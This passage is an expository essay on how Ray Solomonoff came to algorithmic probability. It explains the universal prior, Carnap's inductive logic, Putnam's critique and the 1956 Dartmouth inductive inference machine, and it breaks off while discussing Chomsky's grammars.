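# Solomonoff's account of how Carnap and Chomsky inspired algorithmic probability

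## What did Solomonoff discover, and what kind of document is his memoir?

Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) was an American researcher who studied physics at the University of Chicago. In 1960 he described a general method for predicting how any sequence of symbols will continue. The method is based on a quantity now called algorithmic probability, and using it to make predictions is called universal induction, or Solomonoff induction. The same work made him the first inventor of algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a computer program can be and still produce a given object. In 1997 he published a memoir, "The Discovery of Algorithmic Probability", about how he came to the idea.

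Solomonoff set himself the problem of predicting what comes next in a long sequence of symbols. His 1960 report gives a passage of English text and a long mathematical derivation as examples of such sequences. According to the abstract of *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), his first journal paper on the theory, almost all problems of induction can take this form, provided the sequence holds all the information that bears on the question. A weather forecaster, for instance, could write decades of readings as one string and predict how it continues.

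Bayes's rule gives a way to revise the probability of a hypothesis when data arrive, but it does not supply the prior probability it starts from. Hutter, Legg and Vitányi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, illustrate this gap with a string of one hundred 1s. Tosses of a fair coin produce that string with probability 2^(−100), about 10^(−30), the same as any other hundred-bit string. Yet anyone who saw it would suspect that a simple process had produced it, and Solomonoff's prior quantifies that suspicion.

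### The formula

Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program any other computer can run, and feed it random bits, one coin toss for each. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, a memorial article by two specialists in the field, write it as

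M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

where |p| is the length of a program p in bits and the sum runs over the minimal programs whose output begins with x. A program is minimal here if no shorter beginning of it already produces x. Coin tosses spell out a particular program of n bits with probability 2^(−n), so every extra bit halves a program's weight.

Suppose that only two minimal programs produce x, one of 8 bits and one of 10. Then

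M(x) = 1/256 + 1/1024 = 5/1024.

On a real universal machine, infinitely many programs produce any given string, but most are very long and have almost no weight. Restricting the sum to minimal programs prevents double counting. The 8-bit program followed by one arbitrary bit also yields x, and there are two such 9-bit strings, each with weight 1/512. Counting them would add another 1/256, as would counting the 10-bit extensions, and the total would grow without limit. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1986), Solomonoff makes the same point in terms of probability: if no program on the list is the beginning of another, the programs are mutually exclusive events, and their probabilities add.

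The predicted probability that x continues with y is M(xy)/M(x). In the toy case, suppose the 8-bit program next prints a 1 and the 10-bit program prints a 0, and neither reads any more input. Then M(x1) is 4/1024 and M(x0) is 1/1024, so the method gives the 1 a probability of 4/5 and the 0 a probability of 1/5. The longer program still counts, but with a quarter of the weight because it is two bits longer. If the next symbol is a 0, the shorter program drops out of the sum and only the longer one remains. The method applies Bayes's rule to a prior that favours short explanations and rules out none that a computer can express.

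On a real machine the two probabilities can add up to less than 1, since some programs print x and then run forever without printing anything more. Solomonoff disliked this and preferred to divide M(x1) by the sum of M(x0) and M(x1), which makes the two probabilities add up to 1. He had a long technical argument with other mathematicians about this.

Vitányi (2010), in *Ray Solomonoff, Founding Father of Algorithmic Information Theory*, illustrates how well the method predicts with a sequence in which every odd-numbered bit is random and every even-numbered bit comes from the binary expansion of π. Given enough of the sequence, the formula predicts the π bits almost with certainty and gives each random bit a probability near 1/2, which is the best anyone could do. Solomonoff proved a general theorem in 1978. If a computable rule, possibly involving chance, generates the sequence, and a program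 of b bits can express that rule, then the expected squared errors of all the predictions add up to less than about 0.35b, however long the sequence runs. For a 100-bit program, the total is under about 35.

Solomonoff's 1960 version was less tidy. In that year's report he first gave a string the probability 2^(−N), where N is the length of its shortest binary description, and then suggested counting other descriptions of the same string as well. The weights added up to infinity, because there are 2^n binary strings of length n, and at 2^(−n) each they add up to 1 for every length. Solomonoff added an extra factor for long strings, a fix that Gács and Vitányi call ad hoc. The version above rests on definitions that Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, supplied around 1970, but Solomonoff had combined simplicity, prior probability and the universal computer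 in 1960.

### The choice of machine, and the price

An obvious objection to M(x) is that it is arbitrary, because it depends on which universal machine receives the coin tosses. Solomonoff answered with what is now called the invariance theorem: switching to another universal machine changes the length of any string's shortest description by at most a constant that does not depend on the string.

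Let U be a suitable universal machine and T any other machine. Some finite string r makes U imitate T, so that U prints the same output on r followed by p as T prints on p alone. Every program for T therefore becomes a program for U that is |r| bits longer, so M on machine U is at least 2^(−|r|) times M on machine T, for every x. If T is also universal, the same argument gives a bound in the other direction. The length of the shortest program for a string is called its Kolmogorov complexity, after Kolmogorov, who found the theorem independently. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) describes his 1965 version of the theorem, in which the best programming languages agree on complexity up to an additive constant.

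The constant can still be large. If the string that makes one machine imitate the other is 1,000 bits long, the two machines may disagree by 1,000 bits about a string's complexity. That difference hardly matters for a data set of a hundred million bits, but it can determine the prediction for a sequence of twenty symbols. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, a biography by his widow, writes that the choice of machine would not change the probability ratios very much. This understates the effect when data are scarce, because a 1,000-bit difference in length corresponds to a factor of 2^1000 in probability. Ray Solomonoff was more careful in 1986, when he wrote that the probability values are relatively insensitive to the choice if there is a lot of data.

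A harder limit is that no computer can calculate M(x). One can run all programs side by side and add the weight of each as it prints x, which gives an estimate that never falls and approaches the true value. But nobody can say how close the estimate is, because some programs will still be running, and Turing's result on the halting problem means there is no general way to tell whether they will ever finish. Solomonoff gave an everyday version of this problem. A person who has looked for a pattern in a sequence for a long time and found none cannot rule out finding one in another ten minutes.

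A cleverer definition could not avoid incomputability. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) proves this in a few lines, adapting an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. Suppose a computable method eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly. We can then build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the method gives no higher probability than the other. This sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never learns to predict it, which contradicts the assumption. So a method that eventually predicts every computable sequence correctly has to be incomputable.

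Solomonoff saw this as an advantage: "Incomputability — it's not a bug, it's a feature!" He argued that any computable method must leave some regularities out of its search, whereas his leaves out none and can be approximated as far as time allows. Gács and Vitányi are more reserved, regarding the formula as an ideal that can guide practical prediction. They accept the criticism that it belongs to a different category from the computable sources it predicts as a fair one. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, an introduction to Solomonoff's work, Vitányi says that the results "partially resolve" the old problem of finding a valid prior, which seems about right.

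### The memoir

"The Discovery of Algorithmic Probability" is a sixteen-page paper published in August 1997 in the *Journal of Computer and System Sciences*. Vitányi calls it a scientific autobiography up to 1997. Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, describes it as a fairly detailed account that relates the discovery to the ideas of many prominent thinkers. It is Solomonoff's own recollection, published 37 years after his 1960 report and even longer after his student days. He had probably been telling the story for some time, since Solomonoff (1995) has the same main title, with the subtitle "A guide for the programming of true creativity".

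Later writers outline the discovery briefly. As a student at Chicago between 1946 and 1950, Solomonoff attended the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's lectures. Carnap wanted to base probability on logic alone. In the summer of 1956 Solomonoff took part in the Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, where the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that one might predict a sequence by finding a machine that prints it. That September the linguist Noam Chomsky presented his formal grammars at a symposium at MIT, which led Solomonoff to think again about formal machines in induction. He joined the Zator Company, a small research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, around 1958, worked there on grammars with probabilities attached, and in 1960 issued the report containing the universal prior.

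Grace Solomonoff quotes the memoir at length, including several things that this outline omits. One is an ambition that Solomonoff had long before the theory. He recalled that he enjoyed the discoveries of the past but cared more about how people had made them, and he asked himself, "Was there a general technique to solve all mathematical problems?" He also wanted a general method of finding scientific truths. He recalled that in his first algebra lessons he could not see why one of the axioms was obvious, reversed it, and spent a few happy hours exploring the resulting system until it broke down. He did that for the joy of discovery, whereas he classed algorithmic probability as "goal motivated discovery" and compared it to the search for the double helix.

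His widow dates the goal to 1942, when he was about 16, but the date is from her own narrative and does not appear in the passage she quotes. A letter Solomonoff wrote in 1950 provides some support. In it he said that cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had been his chief scientific interest for four or five years. He also said he had recently worked out a machine that would "think", but had found that it would not work as well as he had expected. The letter is evidence of an interest in thinking machines from about 1945. The family's account is the only evidence for the three years before that.

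### Packing information

The second omission is Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician who in 1948 published a theory in which less probable messages carry more information. For example, a message with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, because 2^(−3) is 1/8.

According to the memoir, this suggested to Solomonoff what he called the "Information Packing Problem", which was to find how much data will fit into a fixed number of bits, or the smallest number of bits that will store a given body of data. He then thought of running Shannon's relation backwards. If probabilities determine how tightly data can be packed, then a solution to the packing problem should yield probabilities. For example, a text that packs into 3 bits would have a probability of about 1/8. This is nearly the 1960 formula, but one piece is missing.

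Solomonoff still lacked a rule for what counts as compression. He saw that, with a suitable definition, any string could be compressed to a single bit. For example, two people can agree that the symbol 1 stands for the complete text of *Hamlet*. The play then takes up one bit, and deriving its probability from that length gives 1/2. They could make the same agreement about a page of gibberish or any other string, so the probabilities would be meaningless.

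Solomonoff had learned about the Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, some years before he used it for this repair. In 1952 he met Marvin Minsky, later one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, at a conference, and they became close friends. Minsky and McCarthy introduced him to the Turing machine. Solomonoff wrote in the memoir that he had understood formal logic and Gödel's theorems poorly until then, and that seeing them translated into statements about Turing machines "was a real revelation for me". The translation quickly gave him an intuitive grasp of them. Özkural reports that in a paper published after his death Solomonoff named Turing's universal computer, as Minsky and McCarthy had explained it to him, among his inspirations, alongside the ideas of Carnap and Chomsky. The list Özkural gives does not include Shannon.

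The one-bit trick stops working if a universal machine is fixed beforehand, because a description must then be a program that the machine can run without relying on a private agreement. A codebook in which 1 means *Hamlet* amounts to a special machine T. The universal machine can imitate T only after reading a string of instructions r, which must contain the play in full or compressed form. The description of *Hamlet* is then |r| + 1 bits long, so the codebook saves no bits.

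Short descriptions are scarce. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each prints at most one finished string, so fewer than one in 1,024 n-bit strings can be shortened by more than ten bits. A string that can be shortened that much has a real regularity, relative to the machine, which justifies its higher probability.

Grace Solomonoff writes that algorithmic probability solved the packing problem, and it did, provided that the choice of universal machine comes before the data. Someone who has already seen the data can still build a universal machine that prints *Hamlet* when the first bit is 1 and behaves normally when the first bit is 0. The invariance theorem allows this machine, with a constant about as large as the compressed play.

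Solomonoff had encountered both the packing problem and the Turing machine by the mid-1950s. According to his widow, he kept working with Turing machines and coding methods for several years after Dartmouth but still had no good way to combine them.

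## What did Solomonoff take from Carnap?

Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) was a German-born philosopher who wanted to analyse scientific reasoning with formal logic. When Solomonoff was a student at Chicago, Carnap was teaching there and developing an inductive logic, a theory for calculating how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He published it in 1950 in *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Solomonoff took the framework of his own method from this theory. Both give every possible course of events a probability before seeing any data and calculate predictions from those probabilities, but Solomonoff disagreed with Carnap about what the probabilities should be.

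### Carnap's inductive logic

In *On Inductive Logic*, a summary that came out five years before the book, Carnap (1945) distinguished two meanings of "probability". One is the long-run frequency of a property, such as heads among coin tosses, which we can learn only by observation. The other is a logical relation between two sentences, the degree to which evidence e confirms a hypothesis h, which Carnap wrote as c(h, e). He thought the dispute between the two schools of probability was futile, because they had different concepts in mind and science needs both.

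Carnap treated logical probability as an extension of deduction. Evidence entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible case where the evidence is true. If the hypothesis is true in only some of those cases, the evidence partially entails it, and c(h, e) measures how large a part of those cases that is.

This requires a list of the possible cases and a weight for each. Carnap began with a simple formal language that has names for individuals and predicates for their properties and relations. A state-description is a sentence that settles every question the language can express. With three balls and the single predicate "red", there are eight state-descriptions, since each ball is either red or not. Each receives a positive weight m, and the weights add up to 1. The weight of any other sentence is the total weight of the state-descriptions in which it is true, and

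c(h, e) = m(e and h) / m(e).

This has the same form as Solomonoff's M(xy)/M(x). By itself it allows any positive weights that add up to 1. Carnap narrowed the choice by requiring inductive logic to treat all individuals alike, so that two state-descriptions with the same number of red balls have the same weight. He then gave every possible number of red balls the same total weight, and called the resulting measure m*.

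In this example, 1 stands for a red ball and 0 for any other. A string for three balls can contain zero, one, two or three 1s, and m* gives each of these numbers a weight of 1/4. Only 111 has three 1s, so it gets the whole 1/4, while 110, 101 and 011 share theirs and get 1/12 each. The strings that begin with two 1s, 111 and 110, have a total weight of 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, so if the first two balls are red, the third is red with probability (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4. In general, after k ones in n trials, m* gives the next 1 a probability of (k+1)/(n+2). This is the rule of succession, which Laplace had found in the eighteenth century. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, a philosophical study of Solomonoff's method, considers it an important attraction of Carnap's approach that symmetries in the language are enough to produce a method that learns from experience.

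Carnap considered a simpler measure, m†, which gives all eight state-descriptions the same weight, 1/8. He rejected it because it makes learning from experience impossible. Under m†, the first two balls being red has weight 1/4 and all three being red has weight 1/8, so after two red balls the probability that the third is red is 1/2, the same as before any were observed. It stays at 1/2 however many red balls are observed.

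### The alternating string

Suppose the observations so far are 0101010101. Five of the ten are 1s, so m* gives a probability of 6/12, or one half, that the next observation is a 1. Most people would confidently predict a 0.

The measure m* ignores the order of symbols. It divides a total weight of 1/11 equally among the 252 strings of length ten with five 1s, so each gets 1/2772, whether it alternates, begins with five 0s or has no pattern. Even after a hundred repetitions of "01", the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 101/202, or one half.

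In 1952 Carnap replaced m* with a family of measures that learn at different speeds. For a single yes-or-no property, after k 1s in n observations, they give the next 1 a probability of (k + λ/2)/(n + λ). A larger λ means slower learning, and λ = 2 gives m* again. None of these measures can learn to predict an alternating sequence, because whenever k is half of n, the formula gives one half for every λ.

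Solomonoff's method can learn it, because a short program prints "01" over and over. A program that prints the same ten symbols and then a 1 also has to specify where the pattern breaks, which might take another ten bits. If these two programs had nearly all the weight, the next symbol would be a 0 with a probability of about 1024/1025. On a real machine, ten symbols may be too few for such confidence, since a program that lists them could be about as short as one that repeats "01". This is less of a problem for longer strings, because only the listing program has to grow with the string.

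Carnap's measure m* also handles even very simple laws badly. It gives a string of n ones a probability of 1/(n+1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If each 1 stands for a red ball, the law that every ball is red has probability zero in an infinite universe, and no amount of evidence can raise it. After a million red balls, the probability that the next one is red is close to 1, but the probability of the law is still zero. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, use Laplace's rule to introduce this "confirmation problem", and argue that Solomonoff's prior solves it. If a program of b bits prints 1s forever, Solomonoff's prior gives the law a starting probability of at least 2^(−b), which observations can then raise towards 1.

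The alternating string is a less damaging objection to Carnap than it seems. His individuals were things like balls and ravens, and a state-description is a conjunction of sentences about them, whose order doesn't change its meaning. "0101" becomes a pattern only when someone puts the individuals in order. Carnap knew that order matters in some problems and planned a language with coordinates for them. Solomonoff's method needed a measure for such a language, but Carnap had not worked one out.

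### What Solomonoff kept and what he replaced

Solomonoff stated his debt to Carnap most directly in his undated *Notes on Scientific Method*, where he wrote, "The method we are using is essentially that of Rudolf Carnap." The notes mention a search technique that Leonid Levin published in 1973, so Solomonoff wrote them at least 13 years after he discovered algorithmic probability. According to the notes, Carnap represented each possible universe as a long string of symbols. With d kinds of symbol and strings of length n, there are d^n possible universes. Carnap gave each one a probability and calculated the probabilities of continuations "just as we do". His first function could deal only with the regularities of a Bernoulli sequence, which are the frequencies of outcomes in independent trials such as coin tosses, but he regarded it as only a beginning.

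This accurately describes the structure of Carnap's theory, but Carnap wrote about sentences in a logical language, and Solomonoff translated them into strings. Solomonoff's wife, Grace, writes that Carnap tried to describe the whole universe by "a long digital string", but that description is closer to her husband's work than to Carnap's own papers. The translation was important because a computer can print a string, and a program can exploit the order of its symbols.

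Solomonoff also kept Carnap's view that prediction does not need laws. Carnap argued in his 1950 book that the evidence directly confers a probability on the next case. Sterkenburg finds a similar view in Solomonoff's 1964 paper, where Solomonoff states the problem in Carnap's notation and offers methods meant to "bypass the explicit formulation of scientific laws". Sterkenburg also likens Solomonoff's proviso that the sequence must contain all the relevant information to Carnap's requirement of total evidence.

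The *Notes* bring laws back in a practical role. Solomonoff's probability function is usually impossible to calculate exactly, so one approximates it by finding short codes for the data. He described all scientific laws as ways of writing short codes. On this view, physicists need Newton's laws to find short codes, but would not need them if they had unlimited computing power.

Solomonoff replaced Carnap's weights. Carnap spread probability evenly over the possible numbers of red balls, while Solomonoff fed random bits into a universal machine, so that all programs of the same length are equally probable. This is the even distribution that Carnap had rejected as m†, applied to programs instead of to the data. Nothing can be learned when the data get equal weights, but when programs do, regular strings become more probable because short programs produce them. Gács and Vitányi see this as a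 revival of Laplace's principle of indifference, the rule that alternatives are equally probable when there is no reason to prefer one. Carnap (1945) had written in his summary that the principle in its general form leads to contradictions and must be abandoned, though his m* still relies on a restricted version. Solomonoff applied the principle to descriptions of the same length, which makes it precise once a machine is chosen.

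### Languages and machines

In a passage of the memoir that Sterkenburg quotes, Solomonoff gave two reasons for rejecting Carnap's way of calculating the initial probabilities. The probabilities depended heavily on the language used to describe the universe, and as that language became larger and more complete, the predictions depended less and less on the data.

Both complaints hold for m*. Suppose we have observed ten ravens, all black. If "black" is the only predicate in the language, m* gives the next raven a probability of 11/12, about 0.92, of being black. Adding the predicate "female" makes four kinds of raven, two of them black, and lowers the probability to 12/14, about 0.86. In general, the probability is (k+w)/(n+K), where n is the number of ravens observed, k is the number of those that were black, K is the number of kinds the language can distinguish, and w is the number of those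 kinds that are black. Ten yes-or-no predicates distinguish 1,024 kinds, 512 of them black, and the probability is then 522/1034, about 0.505, barely above the 0.5 that m* gives before any ravens are observed.

According to the memoir, Carnap admitted these difficulties and expected that someone would find a way out. He also had a principled answer. Sterkenburg points out that Carnap considered choosing a proper language central to the work, because the right basic predicates determine which regularities it is reasonable to project into the future. Solomonoff treated the symbols as marks whose meaning does not affect the prediction. His criticism is therefore not entirely fair to Carnap, but it does identify a drawback of the theory, which is that the language must be chosen before the theory can give a number.

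Solomonoff writes in his memoir that algorithmic probability overcomes these difficulties, a claim Sterkenburg calls overly optimistic. Before using the method, someone still has to turn observations into discrete symbols and choose a universal machine. The invariance theorem limits the effect of the choice of machine to a constant, but anyone who has already seen a string, such as the text of *Hamlet*, can build a machine to suit it.

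Such a machine can also reverse the prediction for the alternating string. It can be built by adding a rule to a universal machine. If the first input bit is 0, the new machine prints 0101010101 followed by 1s forever, and if it is 1, the machine runs the remaining bits as an ordinary program. The new machine is still universal. If the old machine assigns 0101010101 a probability below 1/100, the new one assigns a probability above 0.99 to the next bit being 1. If the next bit is 0 instead, the added program no longer matches the string, and the two machines make the same predictions from then on.

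So the choice of universal machine brings back part of Carnap's problem. Part of Carnap's problem was also temporary, since with ten predicates and 100,000 black ravens, m* gives a probability of about 0.995. But no amount of data will make m* predict an alternating pattern, whatever predicates its language contains for single individuals. A bad choice of universal machine can only delay the discovery of a computable pattern, because every universal machine can imitate every other. This is an improvement on Carnap, but the choice still matters, and Solomonoff seems to have accepted this later. The abstract of a 2009 paper, which appears in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, lists "subjectivity" among the properties of algorithmic probability, along with completeness, incomputability and diversity.

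### Putnam's argument

Much like Solomonoff, the philosopher Hilary Putnam read Carnap as looking for a single rule that leads from past observations to predictions. Putnam thought such a rule was impossible. As a reason to doubt Carnap, he wrote that if the rule existed, "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)". Solomonoff wanted to build a computer that could do this.

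Putnam wrote his paper in the mid-1950s, but it appeared only in 1963, in a volume of essays on Carnap. He sets two conditions for an adequate inductive method. The method should eventually make confident predictions from any computable pattern that keeps holding, since good scientists would notice the pattern sooner or later. It should also be computable, at least in a weak sense, because otherwise nobody could use it. Putnam uses a diagonal construction, building a sequence that contradicts the method's prediction at every step, to prove that no method can satisfy both conditions.

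Putnam complained that a Carnapian system was "not 'clever' enough to learn that position in the sequence is relevant", and the alternating string is an example of this failure. Carnap answered that his published methods were not subject to Putnam's difficulties, because they assume no order among individuals. Sterkenburg finds this a weak defence, since Carnap intended to deal with ordered individuals eventually.

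Carnap replied mainly by rejecting the first condition. Putnam's example of a pattern was a world in which the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap said that no physicist would seriously consider such a law. He wanted to admit only laws of finite span, in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. Strict alternation has a span of one, so Carnap's own standard would have required him to go beyond m*. The two men disagreed about whether a good method has to learn the prime-number law, which has no finite span.

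Solomonoff's method learns every computable pattern, including the prime-number one, but it gives up the other condition, that the method itself be computable. He can hardly have chosen this to avoid Putnam's argument, because his report came out three years before Putnam's paper. Sterkenburg asks whether it avoids the argument anyway. M is one of the probability assignments that can be approximated from below, and it is universal among them, meaning that it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other gives it. The diagonal construction does not work against this class, so M seems to escape Putnam's argument.

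Prediction, however, uses the ratio M(x1)/M(x). When the estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, the ratio can move either way, so it has no approximation from below. Sterkenburg proves this with Putnam's own argument. Suppose the predicted probabilities did have such an approximation. One could then build a sequence by writing 1s until the estimate for another 1 exceeds one half, which must happen because the method learns to predict endless 1s, then writing a 0 and repeating the process. This sequence is computable, yet the method gives a probability below one half to infinitely many of its symbols, so it never learns the pattern. A version of the argument also works against each looser kind of approximation. No method is therefore optimal among all prediction methods of its own kind, and Sterkenburg concludes that "Putnam was right".

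This conclusion is about optimality and does not affect Solomonoff's convergence theorem. Unlike m*, his method still learns every computable pattern. Putnam favoured a method that keeps a list of the hypotheses scientists have proposed and uses the first one that fits the data. Sterkenburg shows that this method has the same problem, because it misses some patterns whenever the list comes from a computable procedure. Putnam's argument works against any fixed method of prediction, so it gives no reason to prefer his own method to Carnap's or Solomonoff's.

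### Solomonoff and Carnap at Chicago

The sources describe Solomonoff's personal connection to Carnap differently. The memoir, as Sterkenburg quotes it, says that Solomonoff "studied the logical basis of probability with Carnap" while majoring in physics. Gács and Vitányi write in one place that he attended Carnap's courses and in another that the two exchanged viewpoints. Grace Solomonoff calls Carnap his "professor of Philosophy and Probability", and *Biography and Pictures*, a page on the family's website, calls Carnap his "professor of philosophy".

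The best evidence is in Carnap's papers at the University of Pittsburgh, which include four pages of his technical notes headed "R.J. Solomonoff" and dated 18 March 1951. According to Sterkenburg, the notes refer to the theory of information and contain calculations on a measure function defined in terms of Shannon entropy, the average amount of information in a message. Carnap was evidently working through an idea connected with this particular student, which implies much closer contact than Solomonoff just attending lectures. The subject of the notes also supports the memoir's claim that Shannon's theory had made Solomonoff think about the relation between information and probability. It is unclear from the notes which of the two proposed the measure.

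Sterkenburg treats Solomonoff as still a student in March 1951, but Gács and Vitányi write in their obituary that he studied at Chicago from 1946 to 1950 and worked in the electronics industry from 1951. Either he left Chicago later than the obituary suggests, or he and Carnap stayed in touch after he finished his studies.

Two archive catalogues provide weaker support. A folder of Carnap's lecture notes, catalogued as *Probability* and dated 1947–1954, fits the claim that he was teaching the subject during Solomonoff's student years, though it does not show who attended. Solomonoff's *Thinking Machine Notes Archive* begins with 26 pages from 1951–1952 reviewing work on probability, so he was pursuing the subject soon after Chicago.

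The evidence makes it very likely that Solomonoff took Carnap's courses, and nearly certain that the two discussed probability and information at some length. "Studied with Carnap" is a fair description if it means only this. Solomonoff's degrees were a bachelor of philosophy and a master's in physics, and none of these sources mentions Carnap supervising his research. The influence after 1951 seems to have run only from Carnap to Solomonoff. Sterkenburg looked for signs that Carnap read Solomonoff's later work and found none.

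## What did Dartmouth and Chomsky's grammars add between 1956 and 1960?

In March 1956 Solomonoff sent off an outline of the work on thinking machines he wanted to do that summer. It began with the question "What is probability?" He already had Carnap's framework, Shannon's relation between probability and information, and some understanding of Turing machines, but it took him four more years to combine them.

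### The machine that learned arithmetic

John McCarthy organised the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence in Hanover, New Hampshire, with Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. In *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, Grace Solomonoff worked out from participants' notes that it ran for about eight weeks, from 18 June to 17 August. About twenty people came, most for short visits, and between three and eight attended a typical session. Only Ray Solomonoff, Minsky and McCarthy stayed all summer.

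Solomonoff filled 175 pages with notes on induction and wrote a report, *An Inductive Inference Machine*, dated 14 August 1956. It describes a machine that learns arithmetic from worked examples. Each example is a grid of symbols, ten wide and seven high. One might contain an equals sign followed by 1001, with 1001 on the line below. Another might contain "∼", the sign for "not", followed by 0101, with 1010 below. The machine then receives a grid with a missing symbol, which it has to fill in.

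Solomonoff's inductive inference machine predicts with small patterns, such as "below every 1 there is another 1", and drops a pattern at the first counterexample. It stores useful pieces of patterns and useful arrangements, which specify where the pieces go relative to each other. It makes new patterns to try by putting stored pieces into stored arrangements or slightly altered versions of them.

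Solomonoff followed the machine through twenty problems on paper. The first few use the equals sign, and the machine learns to copy. Some worked examples with "∼" then contradict all its two-symbol patterns, so it builds three-symbol ones. One of these correctly puts a 0 in a gap that has "∼" to its left and a 1 below it. Two problems later, the gap is one column further from the "∼", so the pattern no longer fits. But both of its pieces, "∼" and "a 0 above a 1", have proved useful, so the machine tries them with an empty column between them and gets the right answer.

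The machine does not always learn what its teacher intended. In the fifteenth problem, Solomonoff wants it to connect "∼" with the swapping of 0s and 1s, but it finds a simpler pattern in the neighbouring column. The seventeenth introduces a new operation, the Boolean sum, whose result in each column is 1 if either number has a 1 there. With no worked example, the machine wrongly answers 1 for a column in which both numbers have a 0. It gets the next three right.

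The machine can build far more patterns than it can test, so it needs an estimate of which are promising. Each piece and each arrangement has a "utility", and the utilities of the parts give a new pattern its initial estimate u. Suppose the machine has faced τ gaps in total and the pattern has applied to C of them without a counterexample. Its utility is then

(C + Wu) / (τ + W),

where W is the weight of the initial estimate. Without data this equals u, and as data accumulate it approaches C/τ. Carnap's 1952 formula, (k + λ/2)/(n + λ), has the same form, with one half as the initial estimate and λ as its weight. By August 1956, then, Solomonoff had a way to give untried hypotheses a prior value and let experience correct it.

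This was still not algorithmic probability. The utilities rank patterns but do not assign a probability to a whole sequence, and the report does not connect probability with program length on a universal machine. The simplified machine hardly uses probabilities, and Solomonoff admitted that one error in the examples could destroy much of its ability to predict. He planned a later version that would output probability distributions.

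When Solomonoff presented the idea on 10 July, Shannon suggested simulating the machine by hand, and McCarthy worried about how long some of the searches would take. Solomonoff conceded in the report that the machine searches exhaustively and is not very efficient. His greatest success that summer was with Minsky, who later said that these ideas "completely replaced" his own approach of making neural networks learn.

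### The computer in the old house

McCarthy had his own general account of problem solving. In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, he called a problem well-defined if a test can confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps. He recalled in *Commentary on "The inversion ..."* (1982) that he wrote the paper in the summer of 1952, four years before it appeared. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955) repeated the definition and added that trying all possible answers in order would solve such a problem, but inefficiently.

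In a talk at Dartmouth, McCarthy argued that every mathematical problem is one of finding, for a given machine M and desired output s, an input p such that M(p) = s. For example, if M multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, factoring 91 means finding two numbers that make M print 91, namely 7 and 13.

Solomonoff asked McCarthy about induction, specifically how to extrapolate a long sequence of symbols describing real-world events. This problem does not seem to fit McCarthy's scheme, because nobody can test a proposed continuation before the events happen. According to the memoir, McCarthy came back the next day and asked him to imagine opening a door in an old house and finding a computer printing out the sequence. The computer has reached the end of the known part and is about to print the next symbol. "Wouldn't you bet that it would be correct?" McCarthy asked.

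The story turns prediction into a search for a machine that prints the known data. It is persuasive because the computer was already in the house and nobody built it to fit our data, so printing a long sequence correctly by luck would be a remarkable coincidence. But McCarthy did not say how to predict when several computers print the same data and then continue it differently. Solomonoff's later formula includes McCarthy's equation, with M(p) required only to begin with the data, and adds the weights that resolve such conflicts.

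Gács and Vitányi say that the idea "got stuck" at this point and the participants left it there. Solomonoff seems to have taken it more seriously. The old house comes from a memoir he published 41 years later, but Grace Solomonoff also found a long note on McCarthy's idea among his notes for 23 July 1956, where he wrote, "This idea may, indeed, work." His August report also has a trace of McCarthy's thesis. In it he calls the machine's search for a fitting pattern a "well defined problem" because there is a definite test of whether a pattern fits.

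Trenchard More, who was standing in for Rochester, recorded that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch discussed Carnap and Turing machines on 25 July. More also recorded the remark that a Turing machine with a random element in its control unit is the same as one with a random tape, the kind that algorithmic probability uses. Solomonoff was present that day, according to More's attendance list, but there is no evidence that he connected the remark with prediction.

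Solomonoff was unenthusiastic about the summer, writing that "Th. research project wasn't very suggestive." The main benefits he listed were that he had written his report and had it reproduced, met some interesting people, and learned "how poor most thought in this field is". He also noted that the search problem might be important, and that his colleagues might eventually invent a thinking machine just by working on more and more interesting special problems. He did not list McCarthy's computer, so if he thought in July that it might work, he did not yet see it as a major result.

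### Chomsky's paper

In September 1956, a few weeks after Dartmouth, Chomsky read *Three Models for the Description of Language* at a symposium on information theory at MIT. He was looking for a simple grammar that generates all the sentences of English and nothing else. He first considered devices that produce symbols one at a time while moving between a fixed number of states, and found that none could serve as an English grammar. Statistical approximations to English, which choose each symbol based on the last few, did not come closer to the output of an English grammar when they were based on more of the preceding symbols.

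*Chomsky* (2014), a blog post about the paper, lists among its examples an artificial language made up of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. A device with ten states cannot generate all of these strings and no others. By the time it has printed eleven a's, it must have been in the same state after two different numbers of a's. Whatever it can print after one of those numbers it can also print after the other, so it can follow a run of a's with the wrong number of b's.

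A phrase structure grammar generates this language with two rewriting rules:

S → aSb

S → ab

A derivation starts with S and applies a rule until no S is left. Using the first rule twice and then the second gives S, aSb, aaSbb, aaabbb. Each step adds one a and one b, so the number of a's always equals the number of b's. In his abstract, which the website History of Information reproduces, Chomsky called this method of description "essentially more powerful" than the finite-state one.

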